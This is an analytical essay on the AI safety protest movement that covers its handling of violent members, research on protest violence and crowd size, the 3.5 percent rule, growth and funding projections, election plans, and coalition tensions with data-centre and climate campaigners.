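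If Stop AI's account is accurate, moderators did warn him, but he mainly learned from it to keep quiet. The warning protected the forum, while anyone there who might have worried about him lost track of him. A moderator could have written to him privately to ask why he wanted to know, or offered him a call. This might not have helped a man in acute psychosis, but it would have taken only ten minutes.

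Reporting every alarming post to the police would not work well. Suppose 5,000 people use a server and one of them is planning an attack. A moderator who spots nine in ten real attackers and misjudges one harmless person in a hundred would still flag about 50 harmless people and might miss the attacker. The message "It's time to actually act" could easily have come from someone about to write to a senator. A friendly private message is a sensible response to an ambiguous post, and the police are the right people to call about a stated plan or a weapon.

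In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who had planned or carried out terrorist acts largely on their own. In about 64 percent of cases, the person had told friends or relatives what they intended to do. People rarely confide such plans to online moderators, which is a reason for groups to have their online members meet in person. The ladder of engagement brings people together in person for other reasons, but only those who apply to volunteer.

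Stop AI's members knew Kirchner in person, noticed the change in him, and raised the alarm within days. City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank and unsympathetic to the movement, credited the group for this. But after meeting him, his colleagues had judged he was not an immediate threat, and then they lost track of him. Groups also tend to screen newcomers, but Kirchner had founded Stop AI, so nobody had been in a position to screen him.

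Rules against violent talk are weak if founders can ignore them. In September 2024 Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded Stop AI with Kirchner, wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head." Reichstadter is known for blockades and a hunger strike, not for attacking anyone. Still, a marshal in Memphis would have sent home a marcher who talked that way. Stop AI removed both founders in 2025 and says its current leaders are committed to nonviolence in speech as well as action.

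### What violence costs a movement

After the attack on Altman's home, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Elmore, who was arriving in Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, had to answer questions about a man she had never worked with.

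In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow tried to measure the wider political damage from protester violence by studying Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. He compared counties near protests with counties farther away, and traced how newspapers and members of Congress talked about race after different kinds of protest. Nonviolent protests, especially ones that police or vigilantes attacked, moved the discussion toward civil rights, and the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in nearby counties. When protesters started the violence, the discussion moved toward crime and disorder.

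Wasow used rainfall to estimate how the violence after King's murder on April 4, 1968 affected that year's presidential election. Simply comparing cities that had riots with those that didn't could mislead, because they may have differed in other ways that affected how people voted. The murder set off unrest in more than 100 cities, but rain kept some people indoors. Where it rained that week was close to random, and April rain should not change a November vote except by changing how much violence there was. Wasow estimated that the violence moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

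The width of that range shows how uncertain the estimate is. Jonathan Mellon, another political scientist, has collected nearly 200 things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might be another way that rain affects votes. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so a hundred wet counties give much less evidence than a hundred separate experiments.

Violence does not always push voters to the right. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, voters who lived nearer to it became more supportive of spending on public schools. But that riot followed the acquittal of police officers who had beaten Rodney King in a video seen across the country. Many voters already understood the grievance, whereas far fewer understand why someone would attack the head of a software company.

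One scorched gate is also a much smaller event than unrest in 100 cities, and its effect on votes is probably too small to measure. A better comparison may be the 1987 injury of George Alexander, a California sawmill worker. His saw hit a metal spike in a log and shattered, breaking his jaw. Some members of Earth First!, a radical environmental group, had promoted spiking trees to stop logging. Nobody proved that a member had placed this spike, but the timber company and much of the press blamed the group. In 1990 its northern California activists renounced spiking, partly because they wanted timber workers as allies. Talking about a violent tactic can damage a loose movement even if no member uses it.

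### Whether warning of extinction invites violence

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks the groups' apocalyptic language can radicalize young, anxious people even if no one calls for violence, because someone who expects everybody to die can justify almost anything. She wrote Techdirt's commentary on Kirchner, and Fortune quoted her after the attack on Altman's home. In October 2024 Kirchner said on a podcast that "your criminal record doesn't matter" if extinction is near. He was explaining why he would go to jail for blocking a door, but the same reasoning could excuse worse crimes.

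The document police found on Moreno-Gama suggests that he feared extinction too. It doesn't show where he learned the fear, or whether he would have become violent over something else. He could have heard the warning from the people he allegedly wanted to kill. Fortune (2026) notes that technology executives have spent years calling AI dangerous, and that Anthropic had just described its Mythos model as too dangerous to release to the public.

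Violence over AI doesn't require a belief that AI will cause human extinction. In April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note that read "no data centers," according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026).

Some experimental evidence suggests that language matters. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe had people read political messages that were identical except that some used mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, but not among people in general. Approving of violence in a survey is very different from throwing a firebomb, but the result fits Weiss-Blatt's claim that the same words can be harmless to most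 listeners and dangerous for a few.

AI safety groups reply that they make violence less likely. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Fortune that nonviolent organizing is more important after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do." PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that an open and welcoming community directs people's concern toward peaceful action. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Fortune that the Luddites, English textile workers of the early 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

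Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow studied Italian protest from 1966 to 1973 and found that violence became more prominent as mass protest declined. Most protesters had left, and small groups competed for the militants who remained. If an AI safety group attracts a crowd after an accident and most of those people later leave, the few who remain could be in the same position.

American opponents of abortion are a closer parallel, since many of them believe they are watching mass murder. Police made more than 20,000 arrests at clinic blockades in 1988 and 1989. The first murder of an abortion doctor came in 1993, after the blockades had shrunk. That order of events is consistent with the idea that protest prevents violence by giving anger an outlet. But for one activist, Shelley Shannon, peaceful protest seems to have been a step toward violence. She joined blockades before she began setting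 fire to clinics, and in August 1993 she shot and wounded the doctor George Tiller.

The two AI cases don't support a simple version of the safety valve argument either. Kirchner had helped create a peaceful outlet and used it for over a year. Moreno-Gama had found two but barely took part in them. These cases are a biased sample, though, because a frightened person who joined a chapter and calmed down wouldn't make the news. Groups could learn more by keeping anonymous records of how many people brought up violence and what happened after someone talked to those people.

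The groups can't stop warning about extinction without giving up their purpose, but they can choose how they talk about the people who build AI. Stop AI described its blockades as an attempt to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone." A listener who takes that literally may conclude that killing those responsible is self-defense. A warning that companies are trapped in a dangerous race describes the same risk but suggests a treaty as the remedy. The risk of inciting violence is a better argument for PauseAI's rule against attacking people's character than the claim that harsh criticism is a kind of violence.

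Groups should also explain why their beliefs don't justify an attack, since just condemning violence doesn't answer someone who thinks billions of lives are at stake. Killing an executive would be wrong, and it would not stop a race between several companies and at least two countries. It would probably bring the companies sympathy and make politicians less willing to meet the people asking for a treaty. After Kirchner disappeared, John Sherman, a podcaster who had promoted Stop AI, told him much of this in a public plea, warning that violence "would fail miserably." Newcomers should hear these arguments from someone they know, well before a crisis.

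## How many people are needed, and whether there is time to recruit them

One practical argument for staying nonviolent is that more people will join. The best-known numbers for this argument come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Chenoweth later drew from the same research the "3.5 percent rule", according to which campaigns almost never fail once 3.5 percent of the population actively participates. The Englers repeat the figure, and Extinction Rebellion's founding principles include it as the share of the population the group meant to mobilize.

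In Britain, 3.5 percent of the population is about 2.4 million people, and in the United States it is about 12 million. The largest protest by an AI safety group so far drew about 1,000 people. If the 3.5 percent rule applied to AI, the British movement would have to grow more than 2,000-fold.

### What the rule counts

Chenoweth and Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or secede from a state. They counted a campaign as successful only if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result. By that standard, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They thought size explained much of the difference. The average nonviolent campaign had over 200,000 participants, about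 four times as many as the average violent one, partly because far more people are willing to march than to fight.

The political scientist Mark Lichbach suggested in 1995 that no government could survive if 5 percent of its people rose against it. Chenoweth checked the data and reported in a 2013 talk that no campaign had failed after reaching 3.5 percent of the population, and that every campaign that reached that level had been nonviolent. The 3.5 percent refers to participation at a campaign's peak, which researchers usually estimate from its largest event. Repeat participants are not counted again, so 350,000 people who march ten times still count as 350,000.

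In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth warned against relying on the 3.5 percent rule, calling it a tendency rather than a law. The uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 failed although more than 6 percent of the population joined at its peak, and most campaigns that succeeded never reached 3.5 percent. Chenoweth also cautioned that a movement that focuses on reaching the threshold without building wider public support may reach it and still lose.

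Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 percent of campaigns since 2010 had won. Average peak participation had also fallen, from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. One of Chenoweth's explanations is that social media lets people gather a crowd before they have built an organization that can negotiate, plan or survive arrests.

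Large crowds can also result from a government's weakness. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, East Germany, on October 9, 1989, although many expected the police to shoot. The police held back, and within weeks the marches were several times larger. Some of the newcomers probably joined because they saw that the government was losing.

### Why a treaty is different from a revolution

A dictator depends on soldiers, police and civil servants to carry out orders. When a large share of the population is protesting, a soldier sent to clear a square may see his cousin there and refuse. A British prime minister can ignore a march without using force and wait for the next election, in which the other 96.5 percent of the population also has a say.

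Britain came close to testing this on February 15, 2003, when protesters marched in London against invading Iraq. Police estimated the crowd at 750,000 and organizers at two million, or 1.3 to 3.4 percent of the population. A month later, the House of Commons voted 412 to 149 for war.

Protesting is also much safer in London than it was in Leipzig in 1989 or in Bahrain. Where marching could mean prison, each marcher probably represented many people who agreed but stayed at home. A Saturday march to Downing Street may cost only a train fare, so the same turnout is weaker evidence that many others agree. Kyle Matthews made a related criticism in *Social Movements and the (Mis)use of Research* (2020), that Extinction Rebellion had applied a finding mostly about undemocratic governments to policy in a democracy.

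An AI treaty would also need several governments to agree. A British crowd of 2.4 million would have no direct influence over the US or Chinese governments, and 3.5 percent of China's population is about 49 million people.

A treaty may need far fewer people than a revolution, because a government can sign one and stay in power. At PauseAI's November 2026 rally in London, one protester compared a ban on superintelligence to the ban on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987 without anything close to 3.5 percent of their people marching. But the chemical companies could expect to sell substitutes, whereas a pause would block the product AI companies are racing to build. The nuclear freeze march of 1982 also fell well short of 3.5 percent, drawing about 0.4 percent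 of Americans, and it still worried the White House.

### What smaller crowds have done

On April 15, 2009, the day American tax returns were due, the new Tea Party movement held rallies across the country against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended, or 0.14 to 0.26 percent of the population. Comparing districts with large and small rallies would reveal little about what the rallies achieved, because a conservative district would probably have had both a larger rally and more Republican voters anyway.

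In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used rainfall to separate these effects, much as Omar Wasow did with the unrest of 1968. They compared places about equally likely to have rain that day. Where it stayed dry, more people attended, the local movement was stronger afterward, Republicans did better in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought well over one additional Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who didn't attend.

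The results suggest that the rallies turned some attendees into activists, who then went home and persuaded others. If legislators had instead been treating the crowds as an opinion poll, they should have made allowances for the rain. A rally of 60 people could therefore help an AI group even if no politician noticed it, provided those people met one another and had something to do the following week.

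Jonathan Mellon's warning about weather studies also applies here, because rain may affect votes in ways other than by reducing protest attendance. The Tea Party also had sympathetic coverage on Fox News, wealthy backers and a major party ready to benefit from its work. A group that wants both parties to support a pause can't measure its success by how many votes it moves from one to the other.

Charles Tilly, whose account of protest PauseAI relies on, thought politicians judge more than the size of a crowd. In *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004) he described four things that participants try to show:

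- **Worthiness** can mean sober behavior, neat clothes, or the presence of clergy and mothers with children.
- **Unity** shows in matching banners, shared songs and a common demand.
- **Numbers** include signatures and letters as well as people in the street.
- **Commitment** means accepting some cost, such as standing in bad weather or risking arrest.

In earlier essays, Tilly treated worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment almost as if they were multiplied together. Strength in one could make up for weakness in another, but if any was entirely missing, the protest had no effect. By that reasoning, 40 nurses who stand in the rain with one demand might impress a legislator more than 400 people with unrelated placards.

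Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested Tilly's idea in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed Belgian politicians television news reports of a demonstration, edited to vary the four qualities. Numbers and unity most influenced how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. The politicians were reacting to one short clip, and real lobbying lasts much longer.

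This result only partly supports PauseAI's approach. Da Rui and Fournes think a protest sends its signal mostly through numbers, commitment and a consistent message. The Belgian experiment supports the emphasis on numbers and consistency, but gives less reason to think that visible effort can make up for a small crowd.

### How fast the protests have grown

PauseAI's first protest drew only a handful of people. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he and the organizer were the only two at the British chapter's first protest, outside Google DeepMind. Reported attendance since then has varied widely:

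| Date | Organizer and place | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI, Brussels | A handful |
| 2023 | PauseAI UK, London | 2 |
| January 2025 | Stop AI, San Francisco | 18 |
| February 2026 | PauseAI UK and other groups, London | About 300 |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Nearly 200 |
| September 17, 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| October 20, 2026 | Irreplaceable and partners, San Francisco | About two dozen |
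| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI UK, London | About 1,000 |
| December 5, 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds |

The November figure is uncertain because neither of its sources gives a police estimate or explains who counted the crowd. The sources are CiudadCCS, a Caracas newspaper, and Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, an article on a small AI news site. Mills also reports that PauseAI called the rally its largest. The December figure is even vaguer, though *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency LaPresse, also puts the crowd in the hundreds.

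If the two PauseAI figures for London are right, the crowd grew from 300 to 1,000 in just under nine months, doubling about every five months. At that rate, reaching 2.4 million people, or 3.5 percent of Britain's population, would take a little over eleven more doublings (2^11.2 ≈ 2,400), or almost five years, until about August 2031.

Small changes to the assumptions move that date by years:

| Assumption | Doubling time | Date it reaches 2.4 million |
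|---|---|---|
| 300 people in February, 1,000 in November | 5 months | August 2031 |
| The November crowd was really 700 | 7 months | November 2033 |
| The November crowd was really 1,300 | 4 months | August 2030 |
| Only half the February crowd came for PauseAI | 3 months | November 2029 |

The last assumption is plausible because other groups helped organize the February march. In November, PauseAI marched without Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, which held their own march two weeks later. PauseAI's own support may therefore have grown faster than the two totals suggest. But its November march may also have attracted people who would have joined any large AI march that month, and some of them may have gone to the other groups' march too.

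Support also arrived in a sudden burst rather than along a smooth curve. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction. Miller described earlier growth as fairly steady and then said that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed." If at least 20,000 people signed up, no more than one in twenty of them marched in November, even if every marcher was one of the new sign-ups. Getting people to show up takes longer than getting them to sign up.

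Forecasts based on early crowds can be badly wrong, as happened with other movements. By its own count, Extinction Rebellion brought about 6,000 people onto five London bridges in November 2018. If that number had doubled every five months, more than nine million people would have attended its demonstration at Parliament in April 2023, but only tens of thousands did. Greta Thunberg's school strike grew much faster. She sat alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, and thirteen months later organizers counted about four million people at climate protests around the world. Within months, the pandemic had halted mass street protests.

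Turnout at San Francisco protests fell after March. Futurism reported nearly 200 people at that month's protest, which Michael Trazzi, one of its organizers, called the biggest AI safety protest in American history. The September rally that Torrez covered and the October walkout were far smaller, but both took place on working days, while the March protest was on a weekend. The drop therefore doesn't prove that support had collapsed, though it does show that one large protest is little guarantee of high turnout at later ones.

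March attendance also doesn't measure how much everyone else cares about AI. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026), who works at the career advice group 80,000 Hours, argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast. Wiblin thinks governments would act if voters ranked this among their top two or three issues, which they don't yet. A march is useful if it makes bystanders rank AI higher, and a group could measure that with a survey. PauseAI might change more votes by moving AI from tenth to third among the priorities of people who never protest than by doubling the size of its marches.

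Officials can also respond before protests grow large. On September 15, while PauseAI demonstrated outside Downing Street, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a union conference that the government should "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing AI. She was responding to insiders more than to voters. This strengthens the case for funding researchers who speak out, though expressing concern does not commit a minister to imposing restrictions.

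### What the money can buy

According to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the AI safety research nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. That is more than 60 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years (less than $600,000).

Da Rui and Fournes give three possible budgets. With the $300,000 a year they need to survive, they could keep running two conferences a year but not enlarge them. With about $1 million, they would hire two regional organizers and staff for operations, policy and fundraising. With about $3.5 million, they would hire five regional organizers, give chapters roughly ten times as much seed money, and pay for advertising for the first time. Even the largest budget is less than a tenth of Redwood's grant. Whether it would bring in people fast enough depends on how many trained leaders stay.

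Running short of money can slow recruitment well before an organization closes. Even with the donation that extended its budget, PauseAI expected to have money only until about December 2026. A commenter under da Rui and Fournes's post asked what PauseAI was telling volunteers, who presumably wanted to know if the central organization would still exist in six months. A volunteer deciding whether to start a chapter has good reason to wait for the answer, and the group grows more slowly while she waits. The British chapter's November rally shows that local organizing continued, but the chapter was supposed to be raising its own money by then, so the rally is weak evidence about the central organization's finances.

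Gates (2026), the founder of Humans in Control, wrote *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* in a personal capacity. In the November 25 post, Gates says that the time left to slow AI down is probably short and that extra money would be useful within "weeks, not months." Gates argues that grassroots groups get much less than other parts of AI safety, and that this makes them too cautious to attempt anything ambitious. But Gates also concedes that moving money takes time and that turning it into results takes longer. For example, a grant that arrives in January might pay for a new organizer by March and for her first working chapter by the summer.

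More money is reaching AI safety, but much of it goes to election spending rather than local organizing. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that political funds favoring AI safety had become a major force in the congressional elections, while Leading the Future, the industry's network, had raised nothing in the previous quarter. A political fund can buy advertisements in a close race within days, which a local group cannot do. But the advertisements stop after the election, and the voters who saw them have no reason to know one another.

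Stan reports that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies going public. Grassroots groups might then receive money from people who became rich by building the systems the groups want to stop. Humans in Control's announcement says it accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. An employee who gives to a campaign against the AI race has at least taken a position that may put her at some risk, though a critic could still call the money tainted.

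### The plan for the 2028 election

Humans in Control's plan does not require 3.5 percent of Americans to take part. The group wants whoever wins the presidency in 2028 to take meaningful executive action on AI in early 2029. Volunteers in the states that vote first will go to candidates' events and ask what they would do about advanced AI. The group thinks competitive primaries offer the best chance, because some candidates will still be working out their positions.

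One person's question to a candidate can have surprising effects. In May 2019 a volunteer for the American Civil Liberties Union asked Joe Biden whether he would end the Hyde Amendment, which bars federal funding for most abortions. Biden said yes. A month later his campaign said he still supported the amendment. Rivals and abortion-rights groups attacked him, and within about a day he came out against it. As president he left it out of his budget proposals, but Congress kept it in force.

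One volunteer needed only a few minutes to get Biden to change his position, but large organizations had spent decades making abortion an issue that could badly hurt a Democratic candidate who got it wrong. A candidate who gives a poor answer on AI in 2027 may face no consequences unless local voters are already organized. The example also shows that a president's promise has limited effect when the decision belongs to Congress.

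Humans in Control concedes that organizing in person may grow too slowly to matter in 2028. It is trying to make up for this by offering programs that volunteers can join remotely and concentrating on early states, where a modest number of people can get a lot of attention. Candidates usually start campaigning in the spring and summer of the year before the election, so the group needs trained volunteers in those states by about mid-2027, six or seven months after its first day of local presentations.

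Even complete success would bring executive action only in 2029, and an international agreement would take longer. Both would come too late if the danger arrives in 2028.

### Two conclusions from short timelines

Forecasts of when AI might become that dangerous vary widely. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stopped saving for retirement because he thinks AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). Soares is among the field's best-known pessimists, and his forecast could mean any time up to 2036. The September warnings that brought PauseAI so many supporters referred to the end of this decade. PauseAI would still be short of 3.5 percent of Britain by then on the simple five-month projection.

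Researchers' forecasts have also changed quickly. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Since forecasts can shift by 13 years in one year, a group's plan should not depend on the danger coming on a particular date.

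Some people conclude that slow organizing is pointless because the decisive model may exist before organizing produces results. A new leader may need six months of coaching, her chapter needs longer to become known to its legislator, and governments need time to negotiate. Da Rui and Fournes add that restrictions will become harder to impose as governments rely more on AI for defense and other essential services. Someone who expects the crucial decisions within a year should probably fund people who already have access to officials, since a chapter founded next spring would have little influence by then.

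Da Rui and Fournes draw the opposite conclusion, because they think only a movement already prepared for a sudden surge can use it. They want to reach critical mass within two to three years. If a crisis could come at any time, a group that waits for more certainty loses months it could have spent training people.

American activists founded SANE, an organization opposed to nuclear tests, in 1957, six years before the partial test ban treaty. In November 1961, women in about 60 cities held a one-day strike for peace. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962, and when American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow the next July, they agreed on a partial test ban in less than two weeks. The treaty still needed the Senate's approval, and letters to Congress were running heavily against it. President Kennedy encouraged Norman Cousins, one of SANE's founders, to organize a public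 campaign for the treaty. The Senate approved it that September by 80 votes to 19.

Cousins could organize quickly because he had spent years getting to know the people and groups he needed. If he had started looking for them in July 1963, the vote would probably have been over before he was ready. The treaty still allowed underground tests, though, and the arms race continued. A well-prepared movement can help a government take a step it already wants to take, but the movement may have to accept a much smaller step than it asked for.

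A simple calculation shows how much the choice depends on timing. Suppose a new chapter takes 18 months to become useful, and a decisive moment is equally likely at any time in the next five years. The chapter then has a 70 percent chance of being ready in time. If the period is two years instead of five, the chance falls to 25 percent. For a volunteer who takes two months to learn to run a mass training, the chance falls only from 97 percent to 92 percent. The dates are invented, but the example shows that a short timeline is a much stronger reason to prepare quickly than to do nothing.

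Urgency is a convenient argument for fundraisers because it always makes the next donation look like the most important one. Donors can test a group's claim of urgency by asking what it could do with the money in three months. A good answer might be that it could get voters in 20 districts to call their representatives within a day of an accident. If the group can only promise a larger movement by 2029, the donor is assuming that the crisis won't come before then.

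## Whether the extinction warning survives a broad coalition

The movements that AI safety groups copy usually combined several grievances. The 1963 March on Washington was "for Jobs and Freedom," and its organizers wanted a higher minimum wage as well as a civil rights law. Climate campaigners have worked with people who mainly wanted less traffic pollution on their own street. AI safety groups exist to press one technical warning about extinction. They may stay too small to matter if they recruit only people who already believe it, but if they also recruit illustrators, union members and opponents of data centers, extinction may become one of many complaints.

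Cathy Rogers co-wrote a report on AI protest for Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements. She told Transformer that the climate movement's many factions hold together because they share the overall goal of slowing and reversing warming. She suggested that AI groups might find a common aim if they met regularly.

Even a shared platform doesn't guarantee that every partner wins. Congress passed a civil rights law within a year of the March on Washington, but the minimum wage did not reach the $2 an hour the marchers wanted until 1974. An AI safety group can't accept that kind of delay on its own demands.

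### The London march of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI UK organized the march with Pull the Plug, a campaign against harms that AI already causes, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. Pull the Plug was a few months old. One of its founders, Frieda Lurken, had helped to start Extinction Rebellion, and the other, Harry Atkinson, had been a story editor for films, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

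The march's official demand came from PauseAI, whose press release called on the heads of the leading AI companies to support a pause publicly, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle (PauseAI, 2026). But the organizers advertised the march in different ways. PauseAI's invitation circulated under two titles, "AI Safety March" and "March Against the Machines." A separate sign-up page, *March Against The Machines*, began with AI's effects on how people in Britain work, write and talk to each other.

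The speeches were just as mixed. Outside Google DeepMind, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that they had different concerns but all wanted AI to slow down. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organizing director, warned about autonomous weapons and compared the moment to the dawn of nuclear weapons. Rachael Kent, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked whether the marchers trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no!" each time.

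This breadth brought in people AI safety groups seldom reach. The marchers Transformer asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the biggest AI story that week, hadn't been following it. A woman who had come with other picture-book authors and illustrators had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything." Many marchers brought up data centers and water.

People on the same march disagreed about its message. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, but a marcher who fears extinction complained in a comment under da Rui and Fournes's post that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned it. More than one person spoke for PauseAI, so both accounts may be accurate. The blogger sayyesdono complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that there was too much "doomer" talk and too little about the AI people actually encounter.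 Real Media's *Pull The Plug* described the march as a call for regulation by people who were not against AI itself.

The extinction warning can easily drop out of a conversation with the public. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer recalls a passerby asking about her biggest fears. She thought of war and surveillance, but found them hard to explain to a stranger, so she began with the energy and water that data centers use. He turned out to be a lawyer who worried about his own job, and in her account neither of them mentioned extinction.

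### What happened at the closing assembly

After the march, people gathered in a church to discuss AI in small groups. Da Rui and Fournes write that participants who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord." If so, the march would be good evidence that a broad coalition can lead people to PauseAI's position.

The marcher who commented under their post was at the assembly and says this didn't happen. About eight people sat at each table and shared their worries. One person from each table then summarized them for the room, and someone combined the summaries into a longer list. Extinction was on several tables' lists, but only because people who already feared it had brought it up. Before the march began, the organizers had agreed on the demand for a pause.

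Other recollections fit the commenter's account better. At one table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three about other things. Participants at another table reported agreeing that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer describes a discussion of fears, hopes and safeguards but mentions no common conclusion. Da Rui and Fournes may have heard about one table where people changed their minds, but they were also raising money, and they offer no vote or written record from the assembly.

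The volunteer says the marchers were "asking for a pause," but she and PauseAI disagree about when it should end. She wanted AI companies to stop long enough for the public to decide what to build, whereas PauseAI wants them to stop until somebody knows how to keep powerful AI under control. A government could satisfy her by holding a citizens' assembly, which might then vote to let the companies carry on.

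PauseAI could easily test its claim at the next assembly by asking everyone, when they arrive and again before they leave, to write down their main concern and their view of a pause.

### Recruits who care more about something else

A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. This is one person's impression of a small chapter, but the director has no reason to exaggerate the problem. The director says the chapter keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. If somebody raises data centers, volunteers try to stick to facts and then return to extinction.

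The commenter from the London march liked this answer and said that PauseAI's campaigns to contact British members of Parliament often didn't mention extinction. PauseAI's charter does little to prevent this, because it stops chapters from contradicting the organization's positions, and a chapter can spend a year talking about jobs without contradicting any of them.

PauseAI also says it will openly dissociate itself from general anti-AI sentiment, so that nobody mistakes it for a movement against technology. That is hard to do while marching with a group called Pull the Plug. PauseAI can reply that its partners accepted its demand, and that it needs to meet people before it can persuade them.

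PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" deliberately starts with employment, which people understand immediately, and then moves on to catastrophic risk. In addition to running a survey and holding demonstrations, the French chapter recruited six partner organizations, collected more than 70 personal testimonies and published an opinion article in *Le Nouvel Obs*. This shows that jobs attract attention, but not how many people went on to engage with the argument about catastrophic risk. To find out, PauseAI could count how many supporters who first emailed a politician about jobs later emailed one about extinction.

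Humans in Control trains its volunteers to connect harms that people already see with the loss of human control, which is easier for some harms than others. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt herself although its maker trained it not to, a volunteer can honestly say that companies don't fully control what they build, and that this would be far more dangerous in a more capable system. A data center that raises a town's electricity bills doesn't support that argument, because the company fully controls the building and the town just dislikes the result. Listeners will notice the change of subject when a volunteer goes from electricity bills to extinction.

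### Extinction Rebellion and the data center protests

Climate groups have begun to campaign on AI for their own reasons. Lurken, who helped found both Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, told Transformer that campaigners don't have to choose between present harms and "less likely but very serious scenarios." Pull the Plug's main demand, legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI, closely resembles one of Extinction Rebellion's three original demands. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer who wrote about the February march applied all three to AI: tell the truth about the risks, act now, and decide together.

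The two groups organized a second March Against the Machines on December 5, 2026. Hundreds of people followed giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, demanding state controls on AI and on the growth of data centers. Mills reports that some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us," so the fear of losing control had not disappeared. But the organizers' invitation, Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, privacy, public services and the environment, and not extinction. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs and an "Other" option, but no bloc for people concerned about extinction.

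PauseAI had held its own, larger rally two weeks earlier. Separate rallies make each message clearer, but they also make a student worried about surveillance less likely to meet someone who can explain superintelligence.

Opposition to data centers is growing on its own. Turki (2026) reported in *Europaweite Proteste gegen Rechenzentren am Wochenende* that a coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centres planned protests across Europe for November 6 and 7, 2026, including in London, Paris and Berlin, and demanded an immediate moratorium on large data centers. AI safety groups didn't create this movement and can't decide what it demands, so they can only choose whether to associate with it.

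### The case for giving up some control of the story

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the American left at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks AI safety groups should organize people who are already angry. He told Transformer that organizers begin with the people an issue harms most because "those are the people that are going to fight the hardest." For AI, these might be graduates who can't find work, or women whose faces appear in fake pornography. Few of them belong to AI safety groups. McCoy also expects Congress to pass some kind of AI law whatever the groups do, and he thinks the constituencies that get involved will decide what goes into it.

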